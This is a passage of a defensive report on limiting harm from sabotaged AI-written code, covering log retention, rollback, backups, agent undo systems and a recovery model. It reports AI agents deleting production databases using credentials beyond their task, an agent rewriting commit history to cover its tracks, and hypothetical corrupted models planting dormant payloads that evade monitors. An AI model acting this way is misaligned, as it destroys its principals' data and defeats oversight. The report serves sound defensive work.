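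A better rule would be to keep a session's log for as long as any of its code remains in service, and for some time afterwards. Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If each session produces five megabytes of text, a company with 1,000 sessions a day would add about 1.8 terabytes a year, which fits on a single disk. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* suggests keeping full logs for recent work and simplified or compressed ones for older work. This keeps a repository manageable, but simplifying the older logs would discard the details needed to investigate long-dormant code, while lossless compression would preserve them.

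### The privacy objection

Full session logs can contain customer records that somebody pasted in to investigate a bug, passwords, trade secrets and every question a developer asked. A manager could use them to monitor staff, and an intruder who stole them would learn a lot about the company's systems. Microsoft's *Save, sync, and query session history* warns users to check exported sessions for sensitive prompts, responses and tool output before sharing them. EU data protection law also requires organisations to keep personal data only as long as its purpose demands, and keeping logs in case someone discovers sabotage years later is a broad purpose.

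According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, anyone with access to a repository can see its Copilot cloud sessions by default, and users can archive those sessions but not delete them. That helps investigators, but it also gives many people access to material that few of them need, which is a serious objection to keeping all records where everyone can read them.

Filtering reduces the risk but also removes some evidence. Microsoft's *Query session history with chronicle* describes a session store that keeps up to 1,000 characters of each user message and 5,000 of each response, and removes passwords and access keys before sending data to the cloud. Shortening a message could cut the instruction that misled the agent. A filter might also mistake a backdoor's secret string for a password and remove it from the log, although the string might still be in the code.

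A company can reduce the conflict by keeping two records, a permanent one and a full log. The permanent record would contain only the model version, the session number, the responsible person's staff number, the commits and a hash of the full log. The company would encrypt the full log, require two people to approve any access, and delete it earlier if the law requires. Deleting a full log wouldn't break the hash chain, because the chain covers only the permanent record.

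After such a deletion, engineers could still find everything from the same session or model, but they could no longer see what the agent had read. The permanent record could preserve part of that ability by including a hash of each document the agent opened. If a skill was later found to contain malicious instructions, engineers could compute its hash and find every session that had read that exact version, without having kept anyone's conversations.

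## When can rollback undo the harm?

Rollback returns a system to an earlier version or an earlier state. It can undo harm inside systems the company controls, such as an overwritten record, as long as a clean copy survives. It can't take back a password that an attacker has already read, or guarantee the return of money that has left the account. People also use the word for several different acts, and a company that has just discovered a payload may need all of them:

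| Act | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the agent | The agent writes no more code | All the code it has already shipped |
| Disabling a feature | One part of the program stops running | The code itself, and any damage it has done |
| Restoring an earlier program | Production runs an older version | Damaged data, and any payload in the older version |
| Restoring earlier data | Records return to their earlier values | The program that damaged them |

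### Stopping the agent

OpenAI can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that does this, which also cuts off output if the system fails. The system refuses the job's next request for model output, and the job can't continue without it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes the delay of up to 35 seconds to a cache that briefly stores each job's permission to run.

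An order to halt the agent doesn't stop code it has already shipped, because that code runs without the model. A date check that triggers sabotage in a payment program will still work years after the developer has retired the model that wrote it. The malware Kutscher describes is a partial exception. It queries language models while it runs, to avoid detection, so cutting off its access to them would disable the part that relies on them.

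Stopping the agent still prevents it from adding more code or covering its tracks. The agent in the AISI incident covered its tracks by rewriting the commit history. But removing an author's access can trigger the sabotage. Davis Lu's kill switch activated when his account stopped working, and a payload could check an agent's account in the same way. If the agent isn't currently doing harm, engineers can first disable its account in a test copy of production and see what happens.

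### Going back to an earlier program or earlier data

Disabling a feature is usually the fastest way to stop code that is already running. If the feature has a flag, engineers can switch it off in seconds and leave the rest of the program running. This works only if they know which feature contains the payload and if the flag controls that code.

The deployment system rolls back a program by installing the stored file of a previous release in place of the current one. This can take only minutes, but the old program then has to work with whatever the new one left behind. If the new version changed a data format, the old one may not be able to read recent records.

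Data takes longer to restore than code. A typical database has periodic full backups and a log of every change since the last one. Engineers load a backup from before the damage and replay the log up to just before the first harmful change. They lose the legitimate changes made after that point unless they can separate them from the harmful ones.

The longer the damage goes unnoticed, the more valid data a rollback deletes. Suppose a shop issues 2,000 invoices a day, and a payload puts the wrong price on one in 1,000. After 60 days, about 120 of the 120,000 new invoices are wrong. Restoring the database to its state before the payload activated would remove all 120,000. The shop would do better to keep the current database, run the 120,000 orders through a clean version of the program and correct the invoices that come out differently.

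### Finding a clean version

Rolling back one release works well when the latest release caused the problem, but a dormant payload may be in every version the company has kept. If a company releases once a day and stores the last 30 releases, a payload added two months ago is in all of them. If the payload is triggered by a date, it will also run again as soon as engineers install any of these versions, because the date has passed.

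The program contains the payload from installation, but the data usually stays sound until the payload activates. With the NuGet package that activates in August 2027, a database backup from July 2027 would be fine, but a copy of the program from the same month would not. Many backups are images of a whole machine and contain both the program and the data, so restoring one puts the payload back. Engineers should copy the data out of the image and install a clean program separately. They also need to check for code stored inside the database, such as procedures that run whenever a record changes.

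If engineers have found the harmful lines, the project's history shows when they were added. If they know only the symptom, they can run a binary search, using Git's bisect command. They test a release from the middle of the period, then repeat with the later half if it is clean or the earlier half if it is not. With three years of daily releases, or about 1,100 versions, they can find the first bad one in 11 tests.

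Each test has to trigger the payload reliably, because passing a single infected version sends the search to the wrong half. With the NuGet database payloads, a test that makes 15 queries has a 4% chance of passing an infected version. Over 11 tests, the chance of at least one such mistake could be as high as 37%. With 50 queries per test, that chance falls to about 0.03%. If a payload waits for a secret input, the search doesn't work until somebody finds the input or a way to force the condition.

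By the time engineers find the sabotage, the last clean version may be three years old. It would lack every security fix since then and might not work with current data. Instead of rolling back, the company will usually have to delete the payload from the current source code and recompile the program on machines the saboteur could not reach. Engineers can use provenance records to find other code from the same origin that they should remove at the same time.

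Restoring a clean version of the program is also not enough if an intruder has already used the payload to get in. Kutscher reports that the BRICKSTORM backdoor, which attackers install on network equipment, routinely survives reboots and standard clean-up work. If the company's logs don't go back far enough to show when the intruder arrived, engineers can't tell which backups predate the break-in.

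### Which harms are reversible?

Whether rollback helps depends on where the harm ends up. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that keep their memory and state between tasks, distinguishes between reverting a stored fact, repairing a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. It finds that few systems offer the last. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action compensable if it can't be reversed exactly but a later action can leave the world in an acceptable state. For example, a mistaken charge is compensable because a refund returns the money, although the customer has gone without it in the meantime.

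| Harm | What the company can restore | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | The service, after disabling the payload | Lost time, sales and unsaved work |
| Corrupted records | The right values, if a clean copy or other evidence survives | Decisions that people based on the wrong values |
| Leaked passwords and keys | Security, by issuing new ones | Whatever an intruder did in the meantime |
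| Leaked customer records | Nothing | Copies that others can keep indefinitely |
| Payments | The money, if the recipient or a bank returns it | Money that the recipient has already moved or spent |
| Physical damage | Machinery, by repair or replacement | Injuries and ruined goods |

Stopping a payload quickly matters most when its harm can't be reversed. If a payload copies out 1,000 customer records a second, a company that stops it after a minute can't undo the theft of 60,000 records. A payload that crashes the same service for a minute loses the company a minute of sales. Sharp7Extend, the package that silently dropped commands to industrial controllers, could have caused irreversible harm, because rollback can't undo an accident that happens when a safety system fails to engage.

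### The CrowdStrike outage

Even a crash can be hard to reverse if the machine can no longer accept a repair. CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a security program that runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a fault can bring down the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the July 2024 outage to one part of the sensor expecting 21 input values for a certain kind of detection rule while another part supplied only 20.

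The bug had been in CrowdStrike's sensor since version 7.11, released on 28 February 2024. It did no harm for 142 days because the tests and the first rules accepted any value in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read it. On 19 July the company sent out a rule that checked the field. The sensor tried to read a value that wasn't there, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company released new versions of the sensor in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It sent out the rules separately as configuration data, without staging them. CrowdStrike released the faulty rule at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Machines that came online after that were safe.

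For many others, the reversal came too late. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. *Four lessons Microsoft customers can learn from the CrowdStrike meltdown* (Foley, 2024) describes how the sensor loads early in start-up and how machines got stuck in a loop of crashing and restarting. A machine in that state may not run long enough to download a corrected file. Microsoft published instructions for repairing machines by hand and sent hundreds of engineers to help customers. By the evening of 29 July, ten days after the update, about 99% of the sensors were back online.

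The outage was an accident, but a saboteur could produce the same effect with a payload that stops machines from starting. Companies therefore need a way to repair machines without relying on the software they are trying to replace. CrowdStrike has since added staged releases for its rules, which should catch a rule that immediately crashes machines.

### Knight Capital

Rolling back the wrong part of a system can make the harm worse. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of faulty trading on 1 August 2012. The faulty trading was also an accident. The account below comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

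Knight's order router split customers' large orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which the company had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again.

In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the installation.

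When orders carrying the flag arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked. Engineers looking for the cause removed the new code from the other seven servers. Incoming orders still carried the flag, and those servers still had Power Peg, so they began running it too. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

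The engineers had restored the earlier program but not the earlier inputs. Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped the losses whichever version was at fault. The SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to do this. No version of the program could undo the trades, which left Knight holding billions of dollars of unwanted positions.

### When an agent deletes the database

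AI agents have also damaged production data by accident. In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. According to a post by its founder, Jer Crane, quoted in PC Gamer, the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a credentials problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an unrelated access token that allowed it to delete almost anything, and a single command erased the database and its backups in nine seconds.

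PocketOS's backups were stored so close to its database that one command removed both, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS began reconstructing its records from payment data, calendars and emails. Railway, which hosted the database, at first indicated that it couldn't recover anything but then restored the data, apparently in full, Tom's Hardware (2026) reports. Railway keeps separate disaster backups and has since widened its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours.

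TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* describes a similar case at DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. A Claude Code agent deleted the production database while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours. The owner then added more backups, daily restore tests and deletion protection, but did not change the agent.

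In both cases the hosting company could still recover data that the agent had deleted. The damage was also obvious at once, so a recent copy was enough. A 48-hour delay helps much less if a payload has been altering a few records a day for months.

### Undo systems for agents

Researchers have started to build undo functions into agents. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the text the agent is working from and the files in its workspace each time the model makes a decision. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier point, and the system restores both. The agent also writes itself a note about what went wrong, which remains after the rewind.

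Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on 82 long engineering tasks. With GPT-5.4, the success rate rose from 62.2% to 87.8%. They also restarted each of 50 failed runs from the point of failure, with and without the system. The agent completed 30% of them when it could rewind and 8% when it could only continue. The gain was smaller on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

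One task shows why the choice of restore point matters. An agent had repaired a software library, then ran a tool with the wrong setting and overwrote six test files it was supposed to preserve. An agent that carried on never recovered the exact files. One that started over got the files back but lost its repairs, and failed in all 26 attempts. The agent with the rewind function returned to the moment before the mistake, kept the repairs and finished the task.

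The agent did much better when the system restored both its text and its files. Restoring only the files gave a success rate of 65.9%, slightly above the 62.2% without any rewinding. Restoring only the text lowered the rate to 43.9%. Knight's engineers had a similar problem when an old program received new inputs.

These results are good for honest mistakes, but they provide little evidence about sabotage. In the main tests, a checking program showed the agent which requirement it had failed, whereas a dormant payload fails no requirement. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that the agent also decides when to rewind. An agent that planted a payload deliberately would have no reason to undo it. A company would need to keep the saved states where the agent can't alter them and let someone other than the agent start the rewind.

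The system restores only files in the workspace, so it can't undo a network request or a call to an outside service. Restoring an agent can also repeat such an action. For example, an agent returned to a point before it paid an invoice may pay it again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a recovery system has to record which outside effects have already happened. A bank can also refuse a second payment with the same reference number. Another system, Planarian, records a compensating action for each remote change and carries it out during rollback, but this works only if such an action exists and succeeds.

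Restoration can also miss traces on the server that runs the model. The server may keep intermediate results from text the model has read, to avoid processing it twice. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that results left over from an abandoned line of work changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, even though the request no longer contained the text. If engineers return an agent to a point before it read malicious instructions, it might therefore still act on them, at least in sessions where the server keeps these results.

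When nobody can undo an action, it is safer to check it before it happens. One approach holds outside actions in a queue until a separate check approves them. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that works out the steps needed to reverse an action and shows them before anyone approves the action. A company could let an agent proceed without a person's approval only when such steps exist.

### Attacks on backups

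A saboteur who expects the company to restore its data can attack the backups first. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups did this in 2025, targeting backup systems and the software that manages virtual machines, and deleting backups from cloud storage, so that victims had to pay or rebuild. A saboteur who plants a dormant payload has more time to prepare than most intruders. If the payload has access to the backup system, it could delete every copy minutes before it damages the live data.

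Kutscher recommends keeping backup systems separate from the company's main system of user accounts, and using immutable storage, which prevents anyone from changing or deleting a copy for a fixed period. An AI coding agent shouldn't have credentials for either. These precautions work well against deletion, but immutable storage also preserves records that were already corrupted when they were copied. If the company keeps copies for 30 days and the corruption began 60 days ago, every copy contains some of it. Keeping one copy a month for several years costs much less than keeping every daily copy, and gives engineers older copies to compare with.

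Engineers also need to practise restoring backups. They can load a backup on an isolated machine, check the records against an independent source such as bank statements, and run the program with the clock set forward. This tests whether the backup works and may expose a date trigger before it goes off in the deployed system.

### Rollbacks that remove a security fix

Automatic rollback can reintroduce a security flaw that the company has just fixed. Suppose a release contains both a new reporting page and a fix for a serious flaw, and the page makes the servers run out of memory. The deployment system detects the failures during the canary stage and withdraws the whole release. The servers recover and the alert clears, but the rollback has also removed the fix.

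A rollback that removes a security patch restores a flaw that attackers may already be using. Kutscher estimates that the first attack on a flaw comes, on average, seven days before its patch is released. A saboteur could also cause such a rollback by adding a bug that crashes any release containing a particular fix.

Companies can reduce this risk by releasing security fixes separately from other changes, so that rolling back a faulty feature doesn't also remove a fix. They can also set a minimum version and have the deployment system require a person's approval to roll back past it. But the minimum version may contain a payload that nobody had found when the company set it. Engineers then have to choose between an older version with a known security flaw and a newer one with the payload until they have built a version with neither. They may need to switch off the affected service while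 they build it.

Automatic rollback will also reinstall the sabotaged version if the release that removes the payload has an unrelated fault. Engineers should therefore block every stored release that contains the payload before they deploy the clean one, and keep a copy for investigators somewhere the deployment system can't access.

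## How much of what review misses do these defences recover together?

Recovery is the share of harm that later defences avert after code review misses a payload. If a payload would have cost a company £1 million and ends up costing £100,000, recovery is 90%. Nobody has measured recovery across real companies. A simple model suggests it can be close to 100% for a visible crash, and zero for a payload that destroys a database and its backups at once.

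### Harm at once and harm per day

The model splits the harm into a loss when the payload first fires and a loss for each day after that:

harm = *L* + *r* × *d*

*L* is the immediate loss, *r* is the loss per day, and *d* is the number of days from when the payload first fires until someone has detected and stopped the harm. The dormant period doesn't count, since the payload does no harm then.

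Suppose a payload leaks customer records at a steady rate and would run for 365 days if nobody stopped it. It causes no extra loss at the start, so *L* is zero. If the company finds and closes the leak after 15 days, recovery is 1 − 15/365, or about 96%. If the company takes 123 days, recovery is 1 − 123/365, or about 66%.

These inputs are illustrative. They add one day for repair to the median dwell times Kutscher reports for 2025, 14 days for all intrusions and 122 for espionage. Some intruders stay much longer, and Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives an average of 393 days for cases involving the BRICKSTORM backdoor, which is long enough for a one-year leak to finish.

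The 96% figure is also too optimistic as an average, because a median doesn't reflect how long the slowest cases take. If a company has ten such leaks, finds six after 15 days and never finds the other four, its median is still 15 days, but recovery is only 58%.

The steady rate matters too. If the database holds a million records and the payload copies 100,000 a day, it has copied them all after ten days. Closing the leak on day 15 then prevents only the theft of any new records.

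The harm also continues until somebody repairs the damage, which can take much longer than finding the code. Anchor Hosting's *Someone Bought 30 WordPress Plugins and Planted a Backdoor* (2026) describes an example from WordPress, the software behind many websites. A buyer paid a six-figure sum for a business with more than 30 plugins, or add-ons that site owners install. The buyer's first change, released on 8 August 2025, added a backdoor, and the release notes described the change as a compatibility check.

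The backdoor activated on 5 and 6 April 2026. WordPress.org closed the plugins on 7 April and forced an update onto the affected sites the next day. But on a customer's site that Anchor Hosting examined, the backdoor had already written about six kilobytes of code into a configuration file, which the update didn't change. The injected code showed spam only to Google's indexing program, so the site's owner saw nothing wrong. Anchor Hosting worked out when the file had changed by comparing its size in eight backups.

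If an owner relied on the forced update and cleaned the file 60 days later, *d* would be 60 days instead of about three. Against a one-year baseline, recovery would fall from 99% to 84%.

For a single destructive act on a set date, *r* is zero and the harm is *L*, however quickly anyone notices. The company can avoid the loss only by finding the payload beforehand or restoring the data afterwards. If *p* is the chance of finding it in time and *b* is the share of the loss that backups can restore, then

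expected recovery = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

With a 20% chance of early discovery and backups that restore 90% of the loss, expected recovery is 92%. If the payload wipes the backups first, they restore nothing and expected recovery drops to 20%.

### Four payloads compared

Suppose four payloads stay dormant until the staged rollout is over. Three activate on a set date, and the fourth, the leak, activates when it receives an input that only the attacker knows.

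| Defence | Visible crash | Slow data corruption | Leak on a secret input | One-time destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Runtime monitoring | Shows it within minutes | Rarely shows it | May show a new network destination | Shows it after the data has gone |
| Behavioural diff that continues after release | Shows that the old version still works | Shows the wrong values if the old version is clean | Shows it only if it copies the attacker's request | Shows it too late |
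| Search for dormant code | Can expose it by moving the clock forward | Can expose it if the test checks the values | May find a plain string, but a hashed one requires reading the code | Can expose it on an isolated copy |
| Provenance records | Lead to the author's other code | Show when the faulty version went live | Lead to sessions with the same source | Help only with payloads that have not fired |
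| Rollback | Restores service with a clean version | Repairs what engineers can recalculate | Cannot recall the data | Restores the data if a backup survives |

With some assumed times and repair rates, the model gives very different results for the four:

| Payload | Harm without the later defences | Harm with them | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible crash | 3 days of downtime | 1 hour of downtime | 99% |
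| Slow data corruption | 365 days of wrong values | Found after 180 days, half the values repaired | 75% |
| Leak on a secret input | 365 days of leaked records | 123 days of leaked records | 66% |
| One-time destruction, backups lost | All the data lost | All the data lost | 0% |

The crash has a shorter baseline because even a company with no monitoring would hear about it from its customers. The corruption figure counts only the data values, not the decisions people made based on wrong data, which recalculating the values can't reverse.

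If all four payloads do equal harm, average recovery is 60%. If the destruction does ten times as much harm as each of the others, the average falls to 18%. An overall figure therefore depends heavily on the mix of payloads, which the saboteur chooses. A saboteur who knows that the company recovers quickly from crashes has a reason to choose a different payload.

### Why miss rates cannot simply be multiplied

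Multiplying the defences' miss rates gives their combined miss rate only if they fail independently. For example, five independent defences that each miss 40% of payloads would together miss about 1% (0.4⁵).

Now suppose that 30% of payloads have a trigger that hides them from all five defences, and each defence independently misses one in seven of the rest. Each defence still misses 40% overall, since 0.3 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.4. But together they miss 0.3 + 0.7 × (1/7)⁵, or just over 30%. A company that tested its defences one at a time would get the same scores in both situations.

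| Payloads missed out of 1,000 | Independent failures | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| By each defence alone | 400 | 400 |
| By all five together | 10 | 300 |
| After adding a sixth defence like the others | 4 | 300 |
| After adding one that catches half of what the others miss | 5 | 150 |

With a shared blind spot, a defence that works differently is worth far more than another good one of the same kind.

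Dormancy is the most obvious weakness that some of these defences share. Canaries, shadow traffic and runtime monitoring all depend on what the code does while it runs, so one date check can hide sabotage from all three until the date arrives. A static search of the code and a test with the clock moved forward don't have this weakness, so they complement a canary well, whereas a second canary adds little.

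Another shared blind spot arises when one AI writes the code, the tests and the monitoring rules. Rousseau (2026), in *Stop trying to review AI's code faster*, warns that if the same agent writes the code and the tests with the same misunderstanding of the system, the tests can pass when they shouldn't. Rousseau, who works at Rootly, which sells incident-management software, recommends giving the tests to a separate agent with instructions to look for ways to break the code.

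That should help with honest misunderstandings, but a corrupted model may protect its own payload whatever instructions it is given. A model from another developer is therefore a safer choice for the tests.

Attackers can also create a shared failure on purpose. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes malware from 2005 that made small, systematic changes to the results of high-precision calculations. Its likely targets included programs for crash simulation and structural engineering. A user could have exposed it by repeating a calculation on a clean machine. But the malware came with a worm, a program that copies itself between computers, which could spread it to other machines on the same network, and those machines would then produce the same wrong answer. SentinelLABS has not identified all the target programs, and the harm the malware did, if any, is unknown.

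Similarly, backups can fail together with production if one stolen account gives access to both. Mandiant found that some attackers also lock administrators out of their emergency accounts. It recommends a separate recovery environment where engineers can clean and check systems before restoring them.

A patient attacker may test the defences first. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*, the attackers did a "dry run" with test code in SolarWinds' Orion product before they inserted the SUNBURST backdoor. iTnews' *Researchers detail SolarWinds code injection attack* dates the dry run to the autumn of 2019. Miss rates from ordinary testing don't apply to an attacker who has already found a route that sets off no alarm.

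### Who found the known cases

Publicly reported cases provide a rough check on the model. Besides those described earlier, they include two long-lived backdoors in website add-ons. Sansec's *Backdoor found in popular ecommerce components* (2025) describes 21 add-ons for online shops in which attackers had hidden the same backdoor, disguised as a licence check, starting in 2019. The 2019 versions accepted commands from anyone, while later ones required a secret key that matched a value stored in the code. The attackers had been using the backdoor since at least 20 April 2025, and Sansec estimated that 500 to 1,000 shops were running the affected add-ons.

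ThaiCERT's *Backdoor Discovered in Quick Page/Post Redirect Plugin* (2026) reports a backdoor dating from 2020 in a WordPress plugin that was on more than 70,000 sites. The plugin could update itself from an outside server, which bypassed WordPress.org's controls. Anchor Hosting found the backdoor after alerts about unusual activity on 12 sites it managed.

| Case | Who found it, and how | Time after release | Harm by then |
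|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens spreadsheets | Staff, after they needed the password to fix a failure | About 2 years | Repeated failures |
| Davis Lu's code | The employer, while investigating server crashes | Under 2 years | Crashes and a mass lockout |
| SUNBURST | FireEye, a customer, while investigating its own intrusion | About 9 months | Intrusions at government agencies and companies |
| xz | Andres Freund, through slow logins | About 5 weeks | None known |
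| NuGet database packages | Socket, a security company, by analysing the packages | About 1 to 3 years | None from the dated payloads |
| Online shop add-ons | Sansec, after attackers began to use the backdoor | Up to 6 years | Attackers controlled shops' servers |
| Quick Page/Post Redirect | Anchor Hosting, through alerts on 12 sites | About 6 years | A malicious update in 2021 |
| 30-odd WordPress plugins | WordPress.org closed them after the backdoor woke | 242 days | Hidden spam on customers' sites |
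| fast16 | SentinelLABS, by searching old malware collections | About 21 years | Unknown |

The table leaves out the AISI agent's malicious pull request because a student and the project's maintainer stopped it during review. The incident therefore provides no evidence about recovery after review has failed.

Somebody found the code before it did harm in only two of the nine cases, xz and the NuGet database packages. In six, harm had already begun. Nobody in the table found the code through a canary or a behavioural diff, although such defences could have stopped other payloads that never became public. In seven cases, somebody other than the software's maker found the problem. The exceptions are the two insider cases, in which the employer had both written and used the software.

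Victims of intrusions in general seem to do somewhat better at detecting them internally. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the victim found the first evidence 52% of the time, an outsider reported it 34% of the time, and the attackers announced themselves in the remaining 14%. FireEye's discovery of the intruders in its own network would count as internal detection on that measure, but SolarWinds and its other customers depended on FireEye to tell them.

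The harm column is harder to compare, because install counts can overstate how many people the code hurt. The SUNBURST intruders left most of the exposed organisations alone. In Lu's case, the Justice Department puts the losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars. No case has a reliable estimate of what would have happened without the later defences, so nobody can calculate from the table how much those defences recovered.

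### The cases nobody has found

The table also contains only discovered cases, which makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose saboteurs plant 100 payloads on the same day. Fifty activate immediately, and defenders find them within a week. The other fifty stay dormant for five years, and nobody can find them until they activate. A researcher who counts the known cases after a year will find fifty, with an average detection time of a week or less. The average for all 100 is about two and a half years.

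Surveys of real attacks have the same problem. *package managers need to cool down* (March 2026) discusses William Woodruff's proposal that companies wait some days before installing a new package version. It reports that the window of opportunity was under a week in eight of the ten supply-chain attacks Woodruff examined. A seven-day wait is easy to adopt and would have blocked most of these attacks.

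Waiting before installing a newly released package would do much less against dormant code. The wait helps because other people install the package first and security companies scan it. If the payload does nothing for a year, the early users have nothing to report during that time. Scanners could still find it, but Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* points out that tools such as the company's own GuardDog detect malicious packages only when they have rules for the signs the attacker leaves.

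The discovery of fast16 shows how long a case can go unrecorded. Somebody uploaded its main program to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, nearly ten years before SentinelLABS described it. Almost none of the products flagged it. SentinelLABS came across it while looking for early malware that used a particular scripting language.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because a company that finds a payload in its own code before release, or in the first hour of a canary, can delete it without telling anyone. If this happens often, the public record leaves out many of the best results and makes the defences look worse than they are. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

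### Faster rollback or better review?

Engineers disagree about where to spend the next hour of work. Rousseau would spend it on detecting failures in production and reversing them automatically, and would put little effort into speeding up review. AI is the main author of over 80% of Rootly's proposed changes, and people can't read them as fast as AI writes them.

Rousseau's main example is an accident at Rootly, where an agent moving the company's feature flags to a new provider changed the wrong flag in the wrong system and broke a feature in a test environment for hours. The code was correct, so Rousseau argues that no code review would have caught the mistake. He also cites the software company Intercom, where agents drive 93% of proposed changes and 19% go through without a human reviewer. Downtime from breaking changes fell by 35% while deployments doubled, so downtime per deployment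 fell by about two thirds.

Those figures are encouraging for crashes, but downtime doesn't measure leaks or wrong data. Rousseau's employer also has a commercial interest in the argument. Rousseau himself says of the approach, "I won't claim it works yet."

The model can compare the two kinds of spending. Suppose review currently misses 40% of payloads. One investment cuts that to 30%, and the other halves the time from first firing to repair. The table shows the share of the total potential harm that still gets through:

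| Payload | Now | Better review | Half the time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible crash | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Leak on a secret input | 13% | 10% | 7% |
| One-time destruction, backups lost | 40% | 30% | 40% |

Rousseau's approach does better against the crash and the leak, but it does nothing about the destruction. The table also assumes that the two improvements cost the same, but either may cost more than the other.

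Detection takes 122 of the leak's 123 days and repair takes one, so cutting the repair from a day to an hour would barely change the harm. The company has to find the leak sooner. Rousseau proposes anomaly detection on measurements that reflect customers' problems, and rollback when errors exceed a set budget. A quiet leak causes no errors and no immediate problem for customers, so it wouldn't trigger either.

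Sabotage undermines the argument some people make for not reviewing AI-written code at all. The blog apenwarr.ca describes this argument before rejecting it: if code becomes 100 times cheaper, it needs to deliver only 1% as much value to be a fair trade. But the value of a sabotaged change can be far below zero. Suppose each unreviewed change earns £100, but one in 100,000 destroys £20 million of data. The expected loss from sabotage is £200 per change, so the average change loses the company £100.

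Companies may be giving up review without deciding to. *Agentic Code Review* cites an industry report in which the number of changes merged without review rose by 31.3% and the ratio of incidents to changes rose by 242.7%. It warns that the companies behind such figures, CodeRabbit and Faros, sell products in this market. We also can't conclude from these figures that missing reviews caused the extra incidents, since the volume of AI-written code was rising too.

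*How long before we stop reading the code?*, by Aviator, which sells development tools, proposes moving the human check to before the code is written. A person would approve a specification of about eight lines covering what the change should achieve, what it should leave alone and how much it could damage. Approving the specification is a sensible way to catch a badly specified task, but it can't reveal a hidden payload, because a saboteur can follow an innocent specification and add 20 lines that it doesn't mention. The stated limits on damage help only if something other than the agent's code enforces them.

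A more selective rule would require a person to approve any change that nobody can undo. The model strongly supports this, since prevention matters most when *L* is large and backups may fail. But a saboteur can avoid approval at merge by hiding the destructive act inside a change that looks reversible. The company therefore also needs a check just before the program carries out such an act, whichever code triggers it and however long that code has been dormant.

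For example, a database could block deletions of more than 10,000 records a day unless a person approves them with credentials that no agent or program holds. If the database contains ten million records, a payload that stays within the limit needs at least 1,000 days to delete them all. A company that notices after 15 days has lost at most 150,000 records, or 1.5%, even without backups. The limit slows the loss, which gives monitoring and rollback time to reduce it. It would also delay some legitimate bulk deletions, and it wouldn't stop a payload that copies records or fills them with wrong values.
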